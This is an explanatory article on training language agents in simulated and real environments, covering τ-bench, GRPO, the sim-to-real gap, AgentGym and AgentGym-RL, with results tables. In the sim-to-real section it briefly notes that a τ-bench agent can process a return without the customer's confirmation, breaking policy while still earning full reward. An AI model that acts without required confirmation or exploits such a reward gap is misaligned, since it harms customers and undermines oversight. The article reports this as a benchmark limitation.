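# Simulated training environments for self-improving language agents, and when learning from real deployment suffices

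## How a language agent learns from its own actions

A language agent is a large language model that carries out a task over several steps. It calls tools, types commands or operates an interface, and receives the result of each step before taking the next. Its environment is whatever it acts on, plus the rules that determine the result of each action and the score for its work. Developers improve such agents by letting them act, scoring the outcome and training the model on the result. This is usually called self-improvement because most of the training data comes from the agent's own attempts rather than from human examples.

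An agent can learn from actions it takes in a simulated environment, which is software that developers build for training or testing. They can reset it at will, and the agent's actions there have no outside effects. AgentGym, for instance, trains one agent across many such environments. An agent can also learn from real use, where it deals with real customers and working systems. The coding tool Cursor trains a model partly on real use. How much of an agent's improvement needs simulation, and how much can come from real use, depends on what the training methods require.

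### One booking, from request to reward

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a small simulated airline. The airline has a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, thirteen tools for reading or changing that database, and a written policy that the agent must follow. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer from a script that the agent cannot see.

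In one task, a customer named Mia Li wants to fly one way from New York to Seattle on 20 May, in economy, leaving no earlier than 11 am and as cheaply as possible. She has three bags and would like to pay with two travel certificates. The agent asks for her user ID and trip details, then retrieves her profile from the database with a tool named get_user_details. It finds two direct flights, leaving at 1 am and 6 am, but Mia says both are too early. It then finds four one-stop flights, two of which leave late enough, and she takes the cheaper one, through Atlanta, for $255. The policy allows one certificate per reservation, so the agent proposes using her $250 certificate and charging $5 to a credit card. After she agrees, it calls book_reservation. When the conversation ends, a program compares the airline's database with the one the task's designers had prepared. The two match, so the agent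 earns a reward of 1.

Many agents also write down a thought before each action. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, describe this cycle of thought, action and observation as the pattern of early tool-using agents. In Mia's case, the agent might write that both direct flights leave too early, so it should search for one-stop flights next. Unlike a tool call, this thought can't change anything at the airline.

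Other customers ask for things the agent has to refuse. One wants to change a basic economy ticket, which the policy forbids, so the agent should decline and offer to cancel and rebook. The agent earns the reward only if the final database is exactly right and it has told the customer everything the task required. An agent that finds the right flight but charges the wrong card gets 0, the same as an agent that never searched. GPT-4o, a leading model when the benchmark appeared, solved about 35% of the airline tasks.

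### The loop in notation

Researchers model this loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, and *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines an environment this way. The state sₜ is everything true of the environment at step t, including the full contents of the database and what Mia wants. The agent sees only an observation oₜ, such as a list of flights or a message from Mia, and takes an action aₜ. A transition function P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) gives the probability of each possible next state. In τ-bench, the database part of this function is deterministic code, while the customer part is random because the model that plays Mia may word her replies differently on every run. A reward function R(sₜ, aₜ) returns a number.

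Since the state stays hidden, the agent has to act on the history so far, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, …, oₜ). Its policy π(aₜ | hₜ) gives the probability of each action after that history. For a language agent the policy is simply the model with its current weights θ, written πθ. A trajectory is the full record of one attempt, with all its thoughts, actions and observations. Training looks for weights that make the expected total reward as large as possible:

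J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

E is the average over trajectories that πθ itself produces, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the usual preference training of chatbots, the sum has only one term, because the model gives one answer to each prompt and receives one score for it. An agent takes many steps, and a mistake in the second may not lower its reward until the twentieth.

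### Imitation and reward

The oldest training method, behavioural cloning, needs neither a reward nor a live environment. Developers collect trajectories from an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and adjust the weights to make each expert action more likely given the history before it. Formally, they maximise Σₜ log πθ(aₜ | hₜ) over the recorded steps. But competent experts make few mistakes, so their trajectories give the model few examples of how to recover from one.

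*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model, one trained by imitation and one by reinforcement learning. On clean tool-calling tasks, the imitation-trained version scored 60% and the reinforcement-trained version 64%. The researchers then made the first tool call return an error, such as a timeout, and gave the model another turn. The imitation-trained version's score fell to 2%, while the reinforcement-trained version's fell to 32%.

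In filtered self-training, the model attempts the tasks itself, developers discard the trajectories that earned little reward, and the model then learns to imitate the rest. The training data therefore covers situations the agent actually encounters. But the model learns nothing from the discarded failures, and a task it never solves contributes no data.

Policy-gradient reinforcement learning uses the failures as well. Its simplest form, REINFORCE, moves the weights in the direction

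∇J(θ) ≈ average of (R − b) · ∇ log πθ(actions taken)

where R is the reward of an attempt and b is a baseline, roughly the reward one would expect on that task. The gradient term is the change in weights that would make the attempt's actions more likely. An attempt that beats the baseline pushes the weights that way, and one that falls short pushes them the opposite way. If rewards are 0 or 1 and b is zero, the failed attempts vanish from the average and what remains is filtered self-training. So it is the baseline that lets a failure carry information. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for language models, estimates the baseline with a second network about as large as the model itself, which is expensive.

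### Several attempts at the same task

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper baseline, under the name group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline. The advantage of attempt i, the number that decides how hard training pushes and in which direction, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

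Suppose an agent tries Mia's booking eight times and succeeds twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Every word the model wrote in an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. Words supplied by the environment are excluded. For example, *CriticSearch* (2025), a paper on training search agents, masks out the text the search engine returns because the agent did not choose it.

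The method needs many attempts at each task because it values each attempt only relative to the others, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. In *DeepSeekMath* the model answered each question 64 times, and its score on the MATH competition problems rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. As *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out, when every attempt in a group succeeds or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing about the task from that group. Training therefore needs tasks at which the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. The method also doesn't separate the good steps in a failed attempt from the bad ones. If the agent found the right flight and then charged the wrong card, training discourages both the search and the payment. Zhang and colleagues regard working out which step in a long chain deserves the credit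 as a largely unsolved problem.

Every attempt in a group also has to start from the same point. This is easy in a simulator, which can restore the database and run Mia's script again. A real customer books her flight only once, so a company that wants to learn from real conversations must get its baseline another way, perhaps by averaging over different customers with different requests. Differences in reward then partly reflect who happened to have the easier request.

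The attempts should also be on-policy, meaning that they come from the current version of the model. J(θ) averages over trajectories that the current weights would produce, and a log from an older version contains that version's mistakes but misses the new ones. Slightly old data does little harm. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) describes the standard correction, which multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the new policy's probability for a word to the old policy's. GRPO, like PPO, also clips that ratio, so that words whose probability has already changed a lot stop contributing to the update. But the correction works only while the two versions remain similar, and *DeepSeekMath* avoided this risk by making one update per batch before sampling again. Fresh attempts take computing time in a simulator, while in a live service they require releasing the new model, waiting for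 customers to use it, and training before the data goes stale.

### What simulation and real use each supply

A simulator can be reset and run in as many parallel copies as the hardware allows. Its tasks have known answers, and failure is harmless, so an agent can repeatedly book Mia on the wrong flight without disrupting a real trip. Li and colleagues add privacy and reproducibility, since a real system may change between attempts. They also concede that hand-built simulators are expensive and cover few situations. Establishing the known answers alone took Yao and colleagues a good deal of labour. They rewrote each customer's script until only one final database could be correct, and checked the shop tasks in the same benchmark by running a GPT-4 Turbo agent on each of them more than 40 times.

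Real deployment provides the users, software and requests that designers would otherwise have to invent. Mia Li, a simulated customer, consists of a dozen short sentences of instructions, including one that tells her to volunteer nothing. A real customer has a reason for the trip, may not know which certificates are still valid, and can change her mind halfway through. The real booking system has its own outages and undocumented quirks, and the requests reflect what people currently want. However, deployment doesn't provide correct answers to check the agent's actions against. The company can see that a customer left but has to guess whether she was satisfied. Mistakes also affect real customers, since a wrong booking charges someone's card.

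An agent can learn from simulation or from deployment, meaning real users and real systems, with or without changing its weights. For example, an agent that has seen the airline reject a second certificate can write "one certificate per reservation" in a file and read that file at the start of every later conversation. Li and colleagues distinguish this kind of memory, and changes to the workflow around the model, from training on trajectories and reinforcement learning. A note can take effect after a single conversation, and a person can read or delete it, but it takes up room in the prompt and helps only if the agent finds and follows it. A change in the weights usually needs many trajectories, and no one can delete just one part of it afterwards, but it can alter behaviour, for better or worse, in situations that no note covers.

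### The sim-to-real gap

An agent that does well in simulation may do worse outside it. Roboticists have long called the difference the sim-to-real gap, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, carry the idea over to language agents. For a policy π they define

G(π) = ψₛ(π) − ψᵣ(π)

where ψₛ is the agent's score in simulation and ψᵣ its score on the same measure in the real environment. An agent that solves 90% of simulated bookings and 70% of real ones has a gap of 20 points. They then divide the gap according to which part of the decision process differs.

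An observation gap arises when the agent reads something it would not have read in simulation. Zhou and colleagues cite a bug report in which a user's typo ended up in a made-up tool name and crashed LlamaIndex, a popular software framework for agents. An action gap arises when the available tools differ. In another bug report, two servers offered tools with the same name, and OpenAI's agent software froze. A transition gap arises when the same action has a different consequence. The simulated flight search always responds, while the real one sometimes hangs, and an agent built on the LangChain framework with its default settings could wait for it forever. A reward gap arises when the simulated score leaves out something that matters in practice. Liu and colleagues give cost and delay as their example, since an agent trained only to be correct has no reason to prefer the cheaper of two tools.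 Yao and colleagues acknowledge a reward gap in τ-bench, where an agent that processes a return without asking the customer to confirm breaks the policy but can still collect the full reward.

To measure the size of each of the four parts, Zhou and colleagues perturbed 199 single-turn tool-calling tasks in 22 ways, tying each way to a bug report or a published study. They tested 21 models, mostly small open ones with up to 32 billion parameters.

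| Part of the gap | What the researchers changed | Typical loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos and rewordings | Under 5 points |
| Action | Extra tools with the same name or a similar function | 10 to 20 points |
| Transition | An error message in reply to the first tool call | About 30 points |
| Reward | Misleading tool names, with cost or speed in the descriptions | About 40 points |

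Bigger models were not reliably sturdier. Qwen3-32B lost 38 points to tool errors and Qwen3-8B lost 29.

The disturbances behind these numbers were simulated, and the first tool call failed every time, so the 30 points measure the loss when a tool fails, not the loss that users of a mostly working service would notice. The "reward" disturbances change text that the agent reads, so they could equally be classed as observation disturbances. The ranking also depends on what the tester chooses to disturb. *ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) corrupted tool outputs as well as tool descriptions, and found that bad outputs and observations were the main weakness of the seven models tested.

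Robotics has a standard remedy, domain randomisation, which varies the simulation so widely that reality is likely to fall somewhere inside the range. Zhou and colleagues tried it on a 3-billion-parameter model, training it on disturbed tasks but deliberately leaving out tool errors. The loss from misleading tool descriptions shrank from 45 points to 33, and the loss from tool errors shrank from 32 to 23, even though the training included none. They attribute this to persistence. The model replied in words and made no second call in 47% of its failures on these tests before the training, and in 34% afterwards. This suggests that a simulator need not reproduce every fault for training to help with it, though 23 points is still a large loss.

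### The same request in Chinese

Language gives the clearest worked example of an observation gap. Luo, Kutralingam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Execution*, took an English tool-calling benchmark and translated only the user's request, into Chinese, Hindi and Igbo, a Nigerian language with little presence in training data. The tools, their descriptions and the expected answers stayed in English. Liu and colleagues tabulate the resulting error rates:

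| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 28.5% | 25.5% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0% | 49.5% | 40.0% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0% | 47.5% | 37.5% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5% | 46.5% | 36.0% | 32.0% |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0% | 40.5% | 24.5% | 19.0% |

If we treat the English benchmark as the simulation and Chinese-speaking users as the real deployment, the gap between the two is 15 points for GPT-5 and 41 for Qwen3-Next-80B. The ranking of the models also changes. GPT-5 is second worst in English but best in Chinese, so a company that chose its model by the English scores would have passed over the best one for its Chinese-speaking customers.

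Most of the extra errors in Chinese and Hindi occur when the model picks the right tool but fills in values in the user's language, such as a city name in Chinese characters where the tool expects "New York". When Luo and colleagues translated the request but left the key words in English, several models, including GPT-5, made fewer errors, in some cases no more than on the English original. In Igbo, models seldom copy the user's words into a tool call, but they more often fail to understand the request. Telling the model to use English values helped somewhat in Chinese and Hindi, as did translating the request beforehand or the values afterwards, but none of these fixes brought the error rate down to the English level.

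Some of the gap comes from the scoring. The benchmark requires an exact match, so if a translator renders "queen-size bed" as the equivalent of "large bed", the agent fails unless it recovers the original phrase. A real shop's search box might accept a looser match. In *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026), a much newer agent, Claude 4.7 Opus, still fails some tasks in other languages that it passes in English. The case analysis attributes part of this to translations that dropped a crucial preposition and to an automatic judge that rejected correct answers in the user's language while accepting the same content in English. Changing the language of the tools also lowers success. In *SEATauBench* (2026), the average success rate fell from 0.68 with English tool descriptions to 0.55 with five languages mixed, and the first added language caused a much larger drop than any later one.

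Chauhan, Butler and colleagues (2026) found in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* that supervised training on correct examples removed much of the copied-word problem, and that reinforcement learning added only a little further improvement. Imitation did better here than it did with failing tools, which makes sense because the language a tool expects is a convention, and a demonstration can show a convention completely. The fix didn't require live customers, but someone had to notice that customers write in Chinese, which a benchmark with only English requests would not reveal.

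## AgentGym: one agent trained across many environments

An agent that trains in one simulator learns that simulator's conventions, whether or not its real users share them. Training in many simulators might teach it something more general. *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2024), from Fudan University, was an early large-scale attempt at this. It combines 14 environments, expert demonstrations and a training method called AgentEvol, in which a language model learns from its own successful attempts.

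AgentGym dates from June 2024, and its scores no longer show what agents can do. GPT-4-Turbo, the strongest model in the original comparison, failed about a third of the household tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by how long the tasks they complete would take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, added in August 2025, completes tasks of about 2 hours 17 minutes half the time. By November 2026, models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. AgentGym's internal comparisons remain more useful than its scores because they separate what the agent gained from imitation, from exploration and from a larger supply of tasks.

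### Fourteen environments behind one interface

Each environment runs as a separate service, which the agent's software reaches over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use. All environments support the same basic calls: create a copy of the environment, read the current observation, list the available actions, take a step, and reset. A developer can add an environment by implementing these calls, and a training program can collect attempts from many environments at once.

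Five of the environments are older text worlds that agent researchers use often:

- **WebShop** is a simulated shop with over a million real Amazon products, where the agent must buy an item that matches a written request.
- **ALFWorld** is a household described in text, where the agent finds objects and cleans, heats, cools or moves them.
- **SciWorld**, short for ScienceWorld, sets experiments and measurements from the elementary-school science curriculum.
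- **BabyAI** is a small grid world where the agent sees only a 7-by-7 patch and must reach or pick up objects.
- **TextCraft** asks the agent to make Minecraft items from recipes, in one to four steps.

The other nine are a maze, the word game Wordle, database questions from the BIRD collection, the realistic websites of WebArena, and five sets of tools for weather, films, academic papers, spreadsheets and to-do lists. Together the environments contain 89 types of task, but 70 of these come from BabyAI (40) and SciWorld (30), so the variety is narrower than it first appears.

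Xi and colleagues collected 20,509 task instructions and set aside 1,160 of them as a test set, AgentEval. They also collected 6,130 successful expert trajectories, called AgentTraj, in which the expert usually writes a thought before each action. A larger set from the same process, AgentTraj-L, has 14,485 trajectories and is used to train a baseline agent. If an agent can learn from its own attempts, it should do about as well as this baseline, which has seen more than twice as many demonstrations. In AgentTraj-L, a WebShop purchase takes about 5 turns on average, an ALFWorld chore 13 and a SciWorld task 20.

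### The training loop

AgentEvol starts from Llama-2-Chat-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and works in 11 of the 14 environments. It leaves out WebArena, the spreadsheets and the academic papers, for which AgentTraj has no demonstrations.

1. The model imitates the 6,130 expert trajectories. The result is the base agent.
2. The agent attempts each training instruction once, including thousands for which it has seen no demonstration.
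3. The environment scores every attempt. Only full marks count as success, and the rest are discarded.
4. The training program merges the successes with the original expert trajectories and some ordinary chat data.
5. Training on this mixture starts again from the base agent, not from the latest one. The new agent then returns to step 2.

Four rounds take about twenty hours on eight A100 graphics processors. Steps 4 and 5 keep the agent from drifting as it trains on its own output. When Xi and colleagues merged each round's successes with those of the previous round instead of the expert set, scores fluctuated. In a revised version of *AgentGym* (Xi, Ding and colleagues, 2025), they also tried continuing to train the latest agent, and performance rose quickly but declined in later rounds. They attribute both problems to overfitting.

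One AgentGym example shows the agent before and after this training on a request for black men's trousers in size large for under $50. The base agent searches, clicks on a pair of Wrangler jeans at $63.05 and buys them, for a reward of 0. The later agent opens a product at $16.79, selects black and large, and buys it, for a reward of 1, which is WebShop's score for complete success. But the request also listed a slim fit, a relaxed fit and long sleeves, and the agent bought high-visibility work trousers, which a real customer might have sent back.

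### Why training on successes raises the success rate

The 2024 paper derives AgentEvol's objective from probability theory. Let p(success | τ) be the probability that a trajectory τ counts as a success, which Xi and colleagues take to be proportional to its reward. The agent's chance of success is the average of this quantity over everything the agent might do:

log P(success) = log Σ_τ πθ(τ) · p(success | τ)

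Taking the logarithm doesn't change which agent is best. The sum runs over every possible trajectory, so nobody can compute it directly. The derivation therefore introduces a second distribution over trajectories, q(τ), as an estimate of how an ideal agent's attempts would be spread. The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, a fact known as Jensen's inequality, and this gives

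log P(success) ≥ E_q[ log p(success | τ) ] − KL(q ‖ πθ)

E_q is an average over trajectories drawn from q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's behaviour is from q and is zero when the two match. The right-hand side is a lower bound on the quantity that training is meant to increase, and AgentEvol raises this bound in two alternating steps.

The exploration step holds the agent fixed and looks for the best q. The answer is the agent's own behaviour reweighted by reward, so that q(τ) is proportional to r(τ) · πθₘ(τ), where θₘ are the weights in round m. The learning step then holds q fixed and changes the weights. Only the KL term depends on them, so training should move the agent as close to q as it can, which means making the trajectories that q favours more likely. Together the two moves give the objective

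J(θ) = E[ r(τ) · log πθ(τ) ], averaged over attempts τ by the agent of round m

Suppose on one shopping task the agent buys the wrong item 50% of the time, buys the right one after searching by brand 30% of the time, and buys the right one after searching by colour 20% of the time. The best q gives the wrong purchase zero probability and doubles the other two, to 60% and 40%. An agent that matched this q exactly would always buy the right item.

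When rewards are only 0 or 1, this objective reduces to filtered self-training. The 2025 version states it in this simpler form and renames the method AgentSTaR. AgentEvol follows the two-step loop of *Beyond Human Data* (2023). In this loop, the agent that collects the data stays fixed for a whole round, so its attempts are less strictly on-policy than in standard reinforcement learning.

In theory, no round can lower the success rate if both steps find their exact optimum. AgentEvol only approximates these optima, using one attempt per instruction and mixing in expert data. Its data also favour easy tasks, because an instruction the agent solves 90% of the time supplies, on average, nine times as many examples as one it solves 10% of the time.

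### Wins and losses against more demonstrations

The main experiment compares AgentEvol with imitation learning on the small expert set and on the large one. All three start from Llama-2-Chat-7B. Scores are success rates in percent, except in SciWorld and BabyAI, where they are average rewards on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Environment | Test tasks | Imitation, 6,130 trajectories | Imitation, 14,485 trajectories | AgentEvol | GPT-4-Turbo, no extra training |
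|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 200 | 66.5 | 73.5 | 76.5 | 15.5 |
| ALFWorld | 200 | 77.5 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 67.5 |
| TextCraft | 100 | 44.0 | 60.0 | 64.0 | 77.0 |
| SciWorld | 200 | 26.4 | 74.5 | 38.0 | 14.4 |
| BabyAI | 90 | 69.3 | 74.2 | 82.7 | 72.8 |
| Maze | 25 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 68.0 |
| Wordle | 25 | 12.0 | 36.0 | 12.0 | 88.0 |
| Weather | 20 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 25.0 | 80.0 |
| Films | 20 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 60.0 | 95.0 |
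| To-do list | 20 | 45.0 | 65.0 | 70.0 | 95.0 |
| BIRD | 200 | 8.0 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 16.0 |

Before any of this training, Llama-2-Chat-7B scored 2 or less in every environment, so in most environments the improvement came mainly from imitation. In WebShop, imitation raised the model's score from 0.5% to 66.5%, and exploration added another 10 points.

AgentEvol beat the agent trained on the larger expert set in seven environments, tied with it in the maze and lost to it in three. Several of the wins are small, such as six tasks out of 200 in WebShop and four out of 100 in TextCraft, and could easily be chance. The clear exception is the film tools, where AgentEvol solved 12 tasks and the other agent solved 1. The imitating agents used between 10 and 11 of the 12 turns allowed there, while AgentEvol needed about 3, which suggests that the others often kept querying the database without giving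 an answer.

The losses in SciWorld and Wordle are much larger than most of the wins. An agent can train only on solutions it finds, and the base agent was poor at both tasks. It solved 3 of 25 Wordle puzzles, and after four rounds of exploration it still solved 3. The larger expert set contained solutions the agent would rarely have found by itself. For SciWorld, Xi and colleagues took the correct action sequences that come with the environment and had GPT-4-Turbo add a thought to each step. AgentEvol may also have done worse in SciWorld because the test gives partial credit, while the training loop discards every attempt that doesn't get full marks.

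Other models showed the same pattern. DeepSeek-Coder, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 33.0% on ALFWorld after imitating the small set. AgentEvol raised this to 54.5%, still below the 62.5% it reached by imitating the larger expert set. Llama-2, with 13 billion parameters, started out stronger, and AgentEvol beat imitation of the larger set in all four environments tested, with 71% against 61% in TextCraft.

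GPT-4-Turbo scored 15.5% in WebShop while a far smaller model scored 76.5%, which shows how much a score can depend on knowing an environment's conventions. Xi and colleagues later tested DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which solved every Wordle puzzle but only 5% of the WebShop tasks and 8% of the ALFWorld tasks. It often broke the required output format or made up the environment's replies.

ALFWorld is now close to solved. *Evolving-RL* (2026) reports 96.0% on it. *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) reached 97.0% with gpt-4.1-mini, a small commercial model, by refining written workflows in its prompt without changing its weights. The same method scored 34% on WebShop. That test used a different set of 100 tasks from AgentEvol's, so the score is only loosely comparable with AgentEvol's 76.5%, but the written workflows evidently helped much less in WebShop than in ALFWorld.

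### More tasks helped more than more attempts

In four environments, Xi and colleagues varied what the agent explored and how it used the results. The scores for full exploration differ from those in the main comparison by up to one point.

| Environment | Imitation only | Exploring only the demonstrated instructions | Exploring all instructions | All instructions, three attempts each | Successes and failures, with DPO |
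|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 66.5 | 70.0 | 77.0 | 78.5 | 75.0 |
| ALFWorld | 77.5 | 80.5 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 86.5 |
| BabyAI | 69.3 | 70.7 | 82.9 | 83.6 | 78.3 |
| TextCraft | 44.0 | 49.0 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 58.0 |

Most of the benefit disappeared when the agent explored only the instructions that already had demonstrations. In TextCraft, it then scored 49%, compared with 65% when it explored the full set, even though the full set was only about 50% larger (444 items to craft, compared with the 300 covered by demonstrations). Giving the agent three attempts at each instruction per round instead of one added at most 3 points.

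AgentEvol never compares several attempts at the same task, so in principle it could learn from the one-off requests that come up in real use. But it would still need a reliable evaluation of every attempt, which AgentGym's environments provide automatically.

AgentEvol ignores failed attempts. To test whether learning from them would help, Xi and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to make the better of two attempts at the same task more likely relative to the worse. DPO improved on imitation but trailed AgentEvol in all four environments and used about four times the training resources. The comparison was not quite even, because the DPO pairs came from two rounds of sampling with the base agent, while AgentEvol collected fresh attempts from an improved agent in each round.

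AgentGym also tested PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm with a learned baseline. PPO was unstable when trained across several environments, so the experiments used one environment at a time. It scored 68.0% in WebShop and 69.8 in BabyAI, both barely above imitation of the small set, and 83.5% in ALFWorld. Training required about 15 times the resources of AgentEvol. The paper suggests that a single reward at the end of a long interaction may give PPO too little guidance. These experiments didn't produce a good way to learn from failures, but a successor project, AgentGym-RL, returned to reinforcement learning.

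### Outside the training environments

The 2025 version also tests the agents on unfamiliar tasks and describes the generalisation as strong, but the gains are modest. On types of ALFWorld task that the agent had not trained on, exploration scored 67.5%, against 64.9% for imitation of the larger expert set. On unfamiliar BabyAI tasks, exploration scored 6.2, the same as imitation of the small set. On the academic-paper tools, a completely new environment, it scored 25% against 20%, a difference of one question out of twenty.

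*AgentRefine* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2025) reproduced AgentGym's training on a newer model, Llama-3-8B, and found that it could lower performance outside the training environments. Success rose from 22.4% to 61.9% in ALFWorld and from 7.8% to 18.9% in SciWorld, but fell from 10.0% to 1.7% on planning puzzles that were not part of the training. In Jericho, a collection of text adventure games, the model finished no games before or after training, and its average progress dropped from 24.3% to 12.9%.

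Even in ALFWorld, a familiar environment, AgentGym's success rate fell by 25.6 points on average when *AgentRM* (2025) altered the available actions in the instructions in five ways. The agent may have learned which words to produce after which prompt without learning to read the instructions. Fu and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about agents of this type, which they found repeating a wrong action even after the environment had rejected it. To fix this, they trained an agent on invented environments in which the expert makes mistakes and then corrects them. It did better on the planning puzzles, at 16.6%, and finished 10% of the Jericho games, but it scored lower than AgentGym in the environments where AgentGym had trained.

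### How much of this is self-evolution

The 2024 paper describes AgentEvol as "self-evolution". The agent does find solutions to tasks that nobody has demonstrated to it, and the results above show that this helps, but almost everything else came from people or stronger models.

The tasks came from existing datasets, from generators that follow hand-written rules, or from GPT-4-Turbo, whose suggestions people then checked. Researchers wrote the programs that assigned rewards, often using a reference answer for comparison. The agent also couldn't have started without demonstrations. Of the 1,000 in WebShop, commercial models supplied 700 and human annotators 300. The training loop works through a fixed pool of instructions that it can't extend, and its gains were levelling off in the later rounds. "Self-training on a supplied curriculum" would be a more accurate description than "evolving".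 The 2025 version drops "Evolving" from its title and mostly uses the term "self-improvement".

*Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) extends this objection to the whole field, calling most current self-evolution "largely an illusion" because it stops once people withdraw the tasks and rewards. Some systems since AgentGym remove part of this dependence. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), for example, the model generates its own training tasks. Zhang, Ma and colleagues go further by having an agent explore an unfamiliar website and write notes for later use before anyone gives it a task. With these notes, a 30-billion-parameter model answered 40.9% of the questions in the WebWalker test, up from 22.0%.

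The agent needs no reward while it explores a new site. But to teach it to explore well, the researchers scored its notes by how much they helped with 600 questions with known answers. A stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, provided the first examples.

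## AgentGym-RL: curricula and transfer to unseen environments

AgentEvol, the training loop in AgentGym, needed expert demonstrations to get started and discarded every failed attempt. A year later, in *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University and ByteDance trained a model without demonstrations, using reinforcement learning on its own successes and failures. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a general chat model with 7 billion parameters.

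### Reinforcement learning without demonstrations

Three of the five environments, TextCraft, BabyAI and SciWorld, come from AgentGym with few changes. The other two are more realistic. WebArena consists of working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, plus a map. In Deep Search, the agent answers factual questions using a search engine.

The agent attempts each task eight times (four in WebArena), and every attempt ends with a reward between 0 and 1. GRPO then updates the weights by comparing the attempts at each task. The software restores every WebArena server after each attempt. To run many attempts in parallel, the team also left out WebArena tasks that insert, update or delete content, so the agent practised finding things on websites more than changing them.

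In one WebArena task, the agent has to open a trending post in a forum called "pittsburgh" and subscribe to it. The untrained model clicked the same text more than ten times, although nothing happened. The trained model ran into a "Page not found" error, went back, found the forum through the search box and subscribed.

The team could drop the demonstrations partly because the starting model was better. AgentEvol's starting model could do almost nothing, while Qwen2.5-7B already solved 42% of the TextCraft tasks and 67% of the BabyAI tasks, so it had successes to learn from at the start. Other teams have kept a short imitation stage for websites, where untrained models start lower. Wei, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *WebAgent-R1*, trained web agents with and without this stage and stress its importance. *OpenWebRL* (2026), which trains small models on the live web, also begins with a small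 set of trajectories from a stronger model, because small models often lack sufficient knowledge of browsers.

Xi, Huang and colleagues also tested GRPO, which compares repeated attempts at the same task, against REINFORCE++, which normalises rewards over a batch of different tasks. The 7B model scored 34% in Deep Search with GRPO and 24% with REINFORCE++. In TextCraft, the 3B model scored 75% with GRPO and 28% with REINFORCE++. A company that learns from one-off real requests may have to compare across tasks, which worked much less well in these experiments than repeating the same task.

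### Starting with short interactions

Agents often need many turns to solve a hard task, but allowing many turns from the beginning can destabilize training. When Xi, Huang and colleagues set a limit of 10 turns in Deep Search, the reward rose quickly, then collapsed, and the agent filled its turns with redundant reasoning and repeated actions. With a limit of 5 turns, training remained stable but the reward soon levelled off.

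AgentGym-RL attributes the collapse to noisy rewards, the difficulty of assigning credit over a long attempt, and overfitting to accidental behaviour. Suppose an agent early in training runs seven pointless searches and finds the right answer by chance on the eighth. GRPO gives all eight searches the same positive advantage, so the agent learns to repeat the useless ones too. With a limit of 5 turns, that attempt would have failed, and only more direct attempts would have earned a reward.

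Their solution, ScalingInter-RL, begins with a low limit and raises it in stages. If hₖ is the maximum number of turns in stage k, then

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + δ

where δ is the number of turns added after a set number of training steps. A typical Deep Search schedule allows 5 turns for the first 100 steps, 8 for the next 100 and 10 after that. The paper calls the increment adaptive, but the team fixed the switching points in advance according to the planned length of training, so the limit rises whether or not the agent has mastered the current stage.

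The exact schedule seems to matter little. A later version of *AgentGym-RL* tried seven schedules in Deep Search and got scores between 36.8% and 39.1%, compared with 34.0% without a schedule.

### Scores in the five environments

The table shows success rates, in percent, for the 7B model before training, after ordinary reinforcement learning, and after ScalingInter-RL, and for three large models that had no training in these environments.

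| Environment | 7B, untrained | 7B, ordinary RL | 7B, ScalingInter-RL | OpenAI o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.8 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Deep Search | 18.8 | 34.0 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 36.5 | 40.3 |
| TextCraft | 42.0 | 89.0 | 91.0 | 93.0 | 94.0 | 93.0 |
| BabyAI | 66.7 | 92.2 | 96.7 | 94.4 | 87.8 | 93.3 |
| SciWorld | 1.5 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 41.5 | 12.5 | 4.5 |

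The trained 7B model averaged 61.8% over the five environments, while o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, averaged 62.5%. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and the schedule added between 2 and 6.5 points. The schedule's 4-point gain in WebArena equals only two of the 50 test tasks used here.

Gains were largest in simulated worlds with simple, consistent rules and smallest on websites and in search. In WebArena, o3's lead came from the forum and code-hosting tasks, where it solved 80% and the trained model solved 20%.

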